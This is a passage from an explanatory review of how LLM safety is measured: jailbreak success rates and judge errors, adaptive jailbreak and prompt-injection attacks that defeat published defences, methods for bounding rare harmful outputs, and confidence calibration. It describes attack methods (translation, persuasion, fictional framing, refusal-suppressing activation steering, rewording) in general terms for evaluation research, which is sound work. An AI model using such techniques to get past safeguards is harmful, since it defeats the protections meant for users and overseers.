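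Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length of the model's answers at 512 tokens, because changing the length could move success rates by up to 30% when the judge only searched for certain phrases. Chouldechova and colleagues interpret this effect as a sign of judge error, since adding text to a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless. Mazeika and colleagues also tested candidate judges on difficult cases, such as answers that begin with a refusal and then comply, and found that many earlier judges failed.

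HarmBench runs each model without randomness, so repeating a prompt normally gives the same answer. This makes results easier to reproduce, but it means the standard test doesn't measure what happens when someone tries the same prompt many times.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, addressed answers that avoid refusing but contain nothing useful. They tried to reproduce a published success rate of 43% for translating requests into a less common language, and found that GPT-4's full answers were mostly vague or incoherent. Their 313 requests are specific and answerable, and leading models refuse them when asked directly. The score for an answer is

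(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer rated 0.75 for being specific and 0.5 for being convincing scores 0.625, and a refusal scores 0.

Souly and colleagues compared automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that only checked for refusal phrases scored answers 0.484 too high on average, compared with 0.013 for HarmBench's judge and 0.012 for StrongREJECT's main version. The gap is partly because jailbreaks that get past a model's refusals also tend to make its answers worse, which a check for refusal phrases doesn't measure.

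*JailbreakBench* (2024) was designed to make results reproducible. It archives the prompts that attacks produce, applies the same metrics to every attack and defence, and publishes a ranking. It also accepts adaptive attacks, which a fixed list of prompts would exclude. Researchers can use the archived prompts to check old results, but developers can also train a model to refuse those prompts without making it safer against new ones.

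### Judges under attack

A judge can agree well with people on ordinary answers and still do badly on the answers that decide a success rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this with five attacks on four open models. The researchers used a version of StrongREJECT's judge to pick out answers it considered harmful, then obtained human labels for 6,642 of them. People agreed that 1,437 were harmful, which is 22%. (The paper's text gives 78%, but its own counts show that the two percentages are swapped.)

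Four other judges then classified a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, they did only slightly better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Agreement among judges didn't help much, because nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict on some requests.

The sample excludes every answer that the StrongREJECT judge had labelled safe, so these figures don't measure the judges' accuracy on all answers. The excluded answers include the plain refusals that are easiest to recognise, and any harmful answers that this judge wrongly labelled safe. The experiment can therefore correct for false alarms but not for harmful answers that the judge missed.

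The low share of real failures among flagged answers is compatible with StrongREJECT's good results in 2024. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful and a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. The judge is right 99.9% of the time, but its false alarms outnumber the real failures by about ten to one. One of the five attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gave it many chances to trigger a false alarm. In one comparison, this attack had the highest measured success rate, but it fell to the lowest when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people had confirmed.

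### An experiment on the choice of procedure

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how far such choices can move the results. They ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using 50 requests, and applied three judges. One counted any answer without a known refusal phrase as a success, another was a classifier trained on human preferences, and the last was the language model Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. These are the average success rates over the three models for four of the attacks and for the unchanged requests:

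| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| None | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under two of the three judges and last under the third. Of the 50 final answers from Vicuna that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed, 31 only translated the request back into English, which is useless to an attacker even though it contains no refusal.

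No judge was consistently the strictest. The classifier found no successes for the fictional scenario, while Qwen3-30B found 56 in 150 cases. Without human labels for the individual answers, the experiment can't show which was more accurate. Persuasion had the highest success rate with Qwen3-30B as judge, but Qwen3-30B also wrote the prompts for this attack, which may have given the attack an advantage.

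Another ranking reversed when the limit on answers per request changed. On Vicuna, rewriting had a success rate of 64% with up to 25 answers per request, while the fictional scenario had 32% with one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both attacks at most five answers, the fictional scenario reached 66% and rewriting 16%. They also reduced rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

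They then asked Llama 2-7B each unchanged request 100 times at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. With one answer per request, the success rate had been zero according to all three judges. With 100 answers, it was 100% when judged by refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3-30B. An informal manual check found that the model had given a harmful answer to about 42% of the requests.

Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment only once and don't claim statistical significance. The models they tested are small, and two date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The reversals still show that a ranking of attacks can depend on choices that many papers barely describe.

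### Attackers who adapt

A static test uses attack texts written without knowledge of the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) instead used adaptive attacks, like those described earlier for image classifiers, on 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page.

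"The Attacker Moves Second" tested defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using several kinds of automated search as well as human testers, with considerable resources. The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The earlier tests had relied on fixed attack texts or on weak searches that took no account of the defence.

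*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares static and adaptive prompt injection attacks. Its static tests used the attacks built into AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Its adaptive attackers saw the results of each attempt and revised the injected text. The table gives the strongest attack's success rate, averaged over the defences, if the paper's main comparison states it.

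| Model | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.7% | 41.8% | 20.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | 11.5 points |

Some defences with low static rates had adaptive rates of up to 50%. Some of this difference may come from the choice of cases, because the researchers saved computation by running the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases per model, chosen from vulnerable ones. The much larger gap that Nasr and colleagues found may also reflect stronger attacks and different defences, so neither result can be used as a standard correction for static tests.

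The 2026 paper attributes part of the weakness to how developers train defences. They often use generated examples of attacks, and a defence trained this way can fail against strategies that the examples didn't include.

### What a low success rate supports

Suppose a company reports that published jailbreaks succeeded on 1% of requests, with one attempt per request. If the judge is reliable, this is good evidence that someone who copies those jailbreaks and tries once will rarely get a harmful answer to similar requests. The 1% figure doesn't measure how often an attacker who adapts or keeps trying would succeed. An attack with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts.

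The rate may also be low because the judge misses harmful answers or because the developers trained the model on the test's requests. A short list of requests also leaves a large sampling error, since no successes in 50 requests is compatible with a true rate of several per cent.

Low rates are more useful for tracking changes to one system. If a company uses the same requests, attempts and judge before and after an update, a clear rise in the rate is a warning that something has gone wrong. People should still label a sample of answers from both versions, because a change in the model's style may also change how often the judge is wrong.

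Failures that people have confirmed are easier to interpret, because a single harmful answer proves that the model can produce it, whatever the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of attacks from their criticism, since finding an example doesn't require a valid estimate of how often it occurs.

For a low success rate to count as evidence that a model can resist a determined attacker, the test should include adaptive attacks, report the rate at several numbers of attempts, and give the judge's error rates for that model and attack. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend submitting the unchanged requests for as many attempts as the attack is allowed, which separates the effect of the attack from that of repeated attempts.

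## Bounding the probability of harmful output

An attack success rate depends on how hard an attacker tries. Developers also need to know the probability that a model will give a harmful answer in ordinary use, where most people aren't attacking it but the number of queries is very large. This probability depends on whether the prompt is fixed or varies.

### A fixed prompt and a distribution of prompts

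Language models usually pick each token at random from a set of likely ones, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The harm probability of a fixed prompt is the probability that a judge labels the model's answer to it as harmful.

The harm probability of a distribution of prompts is the average of the individual prompts' harm probabilities, weighted by how often each prompt occurs. Suppose 1,000 prompts are equally common, and one of them gets a harmful answer half the time while the others never do. The harm probability of the distribution is then 0.05%, even though anyone who sends that one prompt has a 50% chance of getting a harmful answer.

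At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely token. A fixed prompt then produces harmful output with probability 0 or 1, and all the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompt.

### Plain sampling

The simplest method is to run n independent trials and count the failures. Each trial samples one answer, either to the same fixed prompt or to a prompt newly drawn from a distribution.

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the harm probability is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3/n. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service with ten million queries a day could produce up to about 3,000 harmful answers daily. Reducing the bound to one harmful answer a day would take 30 million trials without a failure.

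Tests of ordinary size therefore can't detect many failures that matter at this scale. If the true probability is one in a million, 10,000 trials will show no failure 99% of the time, but the service will give ten harmful answers a day on average.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much an evaluation can miss when it samples only one answer per request. They sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests to five open models without jailbreaks, and counted an answer as harmful if StrongREJECT's judge scored it at 0.75 or more.

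| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try at temperature zero | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these failures may be false alarms, because repeated tries also give the judge more chances to flag a harmless answer.

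### Lower bounds from the tree of possible answers

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. Unlike a bound from sampling, it holds with certainty. They treat the model's possible answers as a tree that starts at the prompt, where each branch adds one token. The probability of reaching a point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities along the path to it.

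Suppose a model begins its answer with "Sure" 2% of the time, and 30% of those answers continue with text that the judge labels harmful. The probability of a harmful answer that begins with "Sure" is then 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006. If the search finds one other harmful branch, with a probability of 0.0005, the harm probability is at least 0.0065. Exploring more of the tree can only add to this sum, so it is a lower bound for any search strategy.

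The search stops at the first harmful point on each branch, so it counts no answer twice. It treats every continuation from that point as harmful too, so the judge must keep labelling the text harmful as it gets longer. A list of forbidden words meets this condition, but a language model acting as judge may not. It might change its label, for example, if an answer begins with instructions and then explains that they are a hoax.

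The full tree is far too large to explore, so the algorithm uses the model's internal activations to choose promising branches:

1. Collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model.
2. Average the activations for each group. The difference between the averages is a direction associated with harm.
3. Score each partial answer by its probability and by how closely its activations align with that direction.
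4. Extend the answer with the highest score, using only the 10 or 20 most likely next tokens, and repeat.

This search uses half the computing budget, and completing the most promising answers uses the other half. If the direction is a poor guide to harm, the bound will be weaker but still true. In one experiment, the search found a strange token, "IAA", that the model rarely chose but that led to harmful answers when chosen. Sampling would have been very unlikely to find it.

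The table gives results at a temperature of 1, with the model choosing among the 20 most likely tokens. Each method could generate 1,000 tokens, and answers could be up to 128 tokens long.

| Model | Request | Harmful answers in the sample | 95% interval from sampling | Lower bound from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Explosives | 0% | 0–28.4% | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Explosives | 0% | 0–5.2% | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
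| Llama 3.1 8B | Explosives | 0% | 0–6.8% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Wi-Fi hacking | 0% | 0–9.2% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wi-Fi hacking | 10% | 2.7–23.5% | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Bank robbery | 0% | 0–11.9% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bank robbery | 2.5% | 0.06–13.1% | 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ |

A lower bound on the probability of harmful output can show that a model is dangerous but cannot certify that it is safe. The bound of 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama 3.2 3B means that a service receiving that prompt ten million times a day would give at least four flagged answers on average. The bound for Phi-4 is much smaller, but the search may have missed most of its harmful answers, so Phi-4 is not necessarily safer.

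The Wi-Fi results show how loose these bounds can be. Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest bound in the table, but the same judge labeled about one in ten of its sampled answers harmful, so ranking models by these bounds would be meaningless.

The bounds are this low partly because every answer is improbable. Even if the model gives each token a probability of 90%, a 128-token answer has a probability of only about 1.4 in a million. The same problem prevents the tree from certifying safety. Subtracting the total probability of the harmless answers found from 1 gives an upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer, but a search would have to find an enormous number of answers to bring this bound much below 1.

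The comparison with sampling is also less impressive than it looks, because 1,000 tokens allowed only about 11 to 70 sampled answers per row. Most of the judges were short word lists, which can flag useless answers. For example, one flagged answer listed the explosive itself, under another name, as an ingredient.

### Importance sampling with an unsafe version of the model

Angell and colleagues also estimate the harm probability of a fixed prompt, but without a guarantee. Their method, importance sampling, draws answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the alteration. If P is the original model's probability of giving an answer and Q is the altered model's, the estimate from n answers is

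(1/n) Σᵢ J(i) × P(i)/Q(i),

where J(i) is 1 if the judge labels answer i as harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the altered model gives it 20% of the time. Each occurrence counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of a failure. In 500 tries, the altered model gives the answer about 100 times, so the estimated failure rate of the original model is 100 × 0.0005/500, or one in 10,000. Testers who sampled the original model 500 times would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

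Angell and colleagues create the altered model by adding a vector to the original model's activations, which makes refusals less likely. They can also mix the two models' token probabilities, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. Both options keep the altered model close to the original, which makes the estimate less variable. They set the strength of each adjustment with an automatic search on a tenth of the requests.

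Most estimates from 1,000 altered answers agreed closely with the failure rates in 10,000 ordinary answers. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for the same accuracy. It also worked in tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, with 20 leading questions for each.

The comparison is a reasonable check when the ordinary sample contains enough failures. For example, ten failures in 10,000 answers give a 95% interval of 0.05% to 0.18% for the failure rate. But the comparison can't validate the smallest estimates, some of which are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², because Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no failures in the ordinary sample.

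Importance sampling can also make a model seem safer than it is if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original gives another kind of harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, but the altered model gives it only once in 100,000. A test with 500 altered answers would miss it 99.5% of the time. In the remaining tests, a single such answer would add 0.2 to the estimate, which is 200 times its true probability. These rare overestimates make the estimate right on average, even though nearly every test underestimates the probability.

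The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems.

An estimate for one prompt is also a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated harm probability was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

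### Rare failures over a distribution of prompts

When prompts are drawn from a distribution, a tester must find the few that cause failures while keeping track of how common they are. In 2019, Stefan Webb and colleagues studied this problem for image classifiers using adaptive multilevel splitting, which divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 10% of random inputs reach a first level of severity, 10% of those reach a second, and so on, then one in a million inputs reaches the sixth. A tester can estimate each 10% step from a modest sample.

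*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method, subset simulation, to language models. The paper's program, RareTrap, turns 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt. Small changes to the numbers usually give a related prompt, which lets the program search near prompts that caused long answers. RareTrap needs only the model's answers, so it works on commercial systems.

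One test estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated at least 20,000 tokens in response to such prompts. The program started with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 10% with the longest answers, all at least 878 tokens long. It then generated variations of these prompts that also met this threshold, and repeated the process with thresholds of 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the final set, 33.5% of prompts produced at least 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.03%, after 3,700 queries. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%.

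Eshra and colleagues checked the method against plain sampling in four cases with open models. In each case, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. They don't claim that the method is accurate for probabilities much lower than those they checked. The test also measured wasteful output rather than harmful content, so it shows that the method can work on commercial models but doesn't show how often those models cause harm.

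Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied much rarer events in transformers with one, two or four layers. Each event was the model choosing a particular next token at temperature zero, given a random prompt from one of eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. They found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random prompts, then tested four estimation methods on tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

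Two of the methods used importance sampling on the prompts. One made useful tokens more likely at each position separately, and did better on the smaller models. The other took a random walk through complete prompts, which let it find useful combinations of tokens, and did better on the larger models.

Another method, which did not search for failures, split the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and assumed they were independent. It then combined every first part with every second part, which turned about 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It was more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. The fourth method, which fitted a normal distribution to the difference between token scores, was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

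Wu and Hilton measured error with p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q the estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the measure penalises underestimates more heavily. Before scoring, they adjusted each method's estimates using other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. Someone testing a real model for rare failures wouldn't have known probabilities to make this adjustment, so the errors could be larger.

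They remain interested in methods that don't search, because importance sampling fails when no search can find an example. They illustrate this with a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability. Parulekar and Liu (2026) continue this work in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* by applying rare-event sampling to the activations of trained language models.

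### Forecasts from small samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures among far more prompts than they test. They estimate the probability that each prompt in a small sample elicits harmful output, then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest one in a larger sample from the same distribution.

The method assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest harm probability falls as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a harm probability of about one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The negative natural logarithm has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 100,000 will have a harm probability of about 1.7%. There is some theoretical reason to expect this pattern in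 the extreme tail, but a small sample may not reach far enough to show it.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability of harmful output for any prompt in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For most tests, they replaced the judge with a proxy they could compute exactly, such as the probability of one specific harmful sentence.

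The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the transformed values, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

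Angell and colleagues made a related forecast using their importance sampling estimates. If a share s of prompts has a harm probability above some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. They estimated s from 30% of their reworded requests and accurately predicted the results for the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts different wordings of the same request in both groups.

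### Guarantees over a specified distribution

Some researchers give guarantees instead of estimates for a distribution of prompts. Eshra and colleagues cite Isha Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) on certifying bias and Chengxiao Wang and colleagues (2026) on certifying risks in conversations. Such a guarantee needs an exact description of how to generate the prompts, so that a tester can draw independent samples and compute a confidence interval.

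For some open models, the first 200 random prompts caused so many failures that Eshra and colleagues reported the plain failure rate. These samples were independent, so their counts give Clopper-Pearson intervals for the probability of an answer with at least 20,000 tokens. In the table, the source is the model whose vocabulary and token vectors RareTrap used to build the prompts.

| Model | Source of the prompts | Failures in 200 | 95% interval |
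|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Same model | 200 | 98.2–100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Same model | 70 | 28–42% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-0.6B | 32 | 11–22% |

Unlike the tree method, this method gives an upper bound as well as a lower one, and works for any model that answers prompts. But both bounds apply only to the specified distribution of prompts. The two intervals for the DeepSeek model don't overlap, but both can be right because the prompts came from different distributions. For other models, changing the source of prompts changed the estimate by up to two orders of magnitude.

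The prompts in this test were mostly meaningless strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating its results as failure rates in real use. A distribution that resembles real use is harder to specify exactly. OpenAI has tested models on simulated conversations that resemble real ones, but that method also becomes imprecise when failures are very rare.

### The judge, independent samples and realistic prompts

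When failures are rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber them. More samples or a better estimator will then only give a more precise estimate of how often the judge flags answers, not of how often the model fails. People can check the flagged answers and remove the false alarms, which is practical when few answers are flagged.

Missed failures are harder to correct because nobody knows which harmless labels to check. If the judge catches 90% of harmful answers, the upper bound after 10,000 clean trials rises only from 3.0 to 3.3 in 10,000. If the judge never recognises a certain kind of harm, the trials give no upper bound for that kind. *GenOS* (Priami, 2026), a paper on AI systems that write code, similarly distinguishes learned judges, which usually support only probabilistic claims, from sound checking tools, which can support proofs.

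The bounds from sampling also need independent trials. Priami points out that a provider may change the model during a test or store information between calls. If a service reused stored answers, 10,000 calls might contain only 100 different trials. The upper bound would then be about 3%, a hundred times higher than the tester thought. Testing one fixed version of the model with storage turned off avoids both problems.

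The prompts users send may also differ from those in the test. If no prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the test distribution, the probability of harm is at most ten times as high. An upper bound of 3 in 10,000 then becomes 3 in 1,000. This calculation can cover a gradual change in what users ask, provided the developer can justify the factor of ten.

No such factor limits an attacker, who can send the same rare prompt every time. If one prompt in a million always gets a harmful answer and the others never do, the probability of harm over the distribution is one in a million, but an attacker who finds that prompt will succeed on every attempt. A bound for a distribution therefore can't replace testing with adaptive attacks, and the rewording experiment suggests that an attacker may not have to search for long.

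## Measuring whether a single prediction can be trusted

Most of the metrics so far describe a model as a whole, but someone who has just received an answer needs to know how likely that answer is to be right. Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, usually the highest class probability, and a language model can write a percentage if asked. Evaluators check whether these numbers match how often the model is right, and whether right answers tend to get higher numbers than wrong ones. A model can pass either check and fail the other.

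### Expected calibration error

A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. Evaluators usually group answers with similar confidence into bins and compute the expected calibration error (ECE),

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|,

where bin b holds n_b of the N answers, and the confidence and accuracy are averages for that bin.

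Suppose a model gives 500 answers with 80% confidence and gets 60% of them right, then gives another 500 with 95% confidence and gets 93% right. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11, and the less confident answers contribute 0.10 of that.

Scale Labs, which publishes a ranking for the difficult question set Humanity's Last Exam, reports a root-mean-square version. This version squares the gaps, averages them, and takes the square root of the average, so large gaps count for more. In the example, it gives 0.14.

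Wide bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose half the answers in the 80% to 90% bin have 81% confidence and are right 91% of the time, while the other half have 89% confidence and are right 79% of the time. The bin's average confidence and average accuracy are both 85%, so it adds nothing to the ECE, although each half is off by 10 points.

Very narrow bins cause the opposite error. If every bin holds one answer, a perfectly calibrated model with 80% confidence has a gap of 0.2 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. Its ECE then averages 0.32 instead of zero.

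The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model gets the lowest expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. But the score also depends on accuracy, so two calibrated models can score differently. One that guesses among four options with 25% confidence scores 0.1875, and one that is always right and fully confident scores 0.

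### Calibration without ranking

A model that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 80% has an ECE of zero. Its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to check, because right and wrong answers get the same number.

The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The model above has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random confidences would give. Suppose another model with the same accuracy gives all its right answers 60% confidence and all its wrong ones 50%. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its ECE is 0.42.

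### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a model answers only if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains. The share of inputs it answers is its coverage. Raising the threshold lowers the coverage. It also lowers the error rate on the answered inputs if the model tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Evaluators plot the error rate against coverage for all thresholds.

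In the example with 1,000 answers, the model gets 23.5% wrong if it answers every input. With a threshold of 90%, it answers half of them and gets 7% wrong. A perfect ranking would put all the right answers first, so the model could answer 76.5% of inputs without error. At best, a model with accuracy a makes no errors up to a coverage of a and has an accuracy of a/c at any higher coverage c.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) calls the distance from this ideal curve the selective classification gap. In the example, the gap is 7 points at 50% coverage. The paper attributes the gap to ambiguous inputs, a model too limited for the task, poor ranking, sampling error in the test, and practical problems such as distribution shift.

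The formula for a model's limits contains a slip. Take a problem with two classes, where class 1 is correct 20% of the time at every input, and a classifier that always answers 1. At 20% coverage the ideal curve has no errors, but this classifier is wrong 80% of the time, so the gap is 0.8. The upper bound on the gap is only 0.2. The bound holds if the term for the model's limits instead measures how much less accurate the classifier is than the best possible one on the inputs it answers.

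Their conclusion about calibration doesn't depend on that formula. Common methods for correcting confidence, such as temperature scaling, divide a model's raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. This can lower one prediction's confidence from 95% to 85% and another's from 80% to 70%, but it rarely changes which of the two is higher. The model therefore abstains on almost the same inputs as before at any given coverage. Changing the ranking of predictions by confidence requires new information, for example from the model's internal features or from disagreement among several models.

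Summarising the whole curve in one number can be misleading. Rabanser and Papernot explain that the area under the accuracy curve favours models that are already accurate when they answer everything. Subtracting this area from the area under the ideal curve reduces the bias. AUROC avoids the bias, but a model with a better AUROC can still have a worse accuracy curve.

### Stated confidence in language models

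Recent language models are often overconfident, but the size and even the direction of the error depend on the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles, and all but the smallest were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

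Michael and colleagues varied the difficulty of their questions without changing the type. They asked the models to predict how long a person of a given age and sex would live, and to give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. United States life tables give the actual probability. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. Across all ranges, the average ECE was 0.037 for models designed to reason at length before answering and 0.150 for the others.

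One explanation is that confidence falls less than accuracy as tests get harder. If a harder test lowers accuracy by 40 points but confidence by only 20, a model calibrated on the easier test becomes overconfident by 20 points. People show the same pattern.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, so they would have done better by guessing and stating 25%. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of Google's newer models at the time. Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question.

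Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gives results for newer models. The table compares average confidence and accuracy on 34 chart-reading questions, each in three variants:

| Model | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% | +0.8 points |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 93.6% | 95.1% | −1.5 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.7% | 94.1% | −5.4 points |
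| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9% | 96.1% | −6.2 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% | −7.8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% | +13.5 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same stated confidence, but Gemini made over five times as many errors. A small difference between average confidence and accuracy doesn't prove good calibration, because overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others.

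The models did worse on questions that required combining facts from several financial documents. Accuracy on the longest chains of reasoning ranged from 38% to 71% when the folder also contained irrelevant files. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The study has one author, who works at a company, and only 41 document questions. Some of its conclusions depend on how the grading program matched answers.

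The largest overconfidence was on research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving. After removing unsuitable ones, they compared its forecasts with the results for 87:

| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Solved |
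|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model solved nine conjectures, while its forecasts implied about 54. Its expected calibration error was 0.513, and its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored. Selection probably contributed to this overconfidence, because problems chosen for the model's high ratings will include many that it overrated.

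The forecasts still helped with ranking, though at best they are a guide to which conjecture to try first. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, but with nine successes its standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could be only slightly above 0.5. Some of the solved conjectures also shared a proof method, which further weakens the evidence.

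Training can improve or worsen calibration. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) cites research in which reinforcement learning worsened calibration. According to *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training a model to estimate whether its final answer is correct reduced confident errors without making its reasoning less accurate.

### The trust score

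A model's own confidence may rank its answers badly, so some methods use other evidence. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compare a new input with labelled examples:

1. For each class, remove a chosen share of the examples that are furthest from their neighbours, since they may be outliers.
2. Measure the distance from the new input to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class.
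3. Measure the distance to the nearest remaining example of any other class.
4. Divide the distance from step 3 by the distance from step 2.

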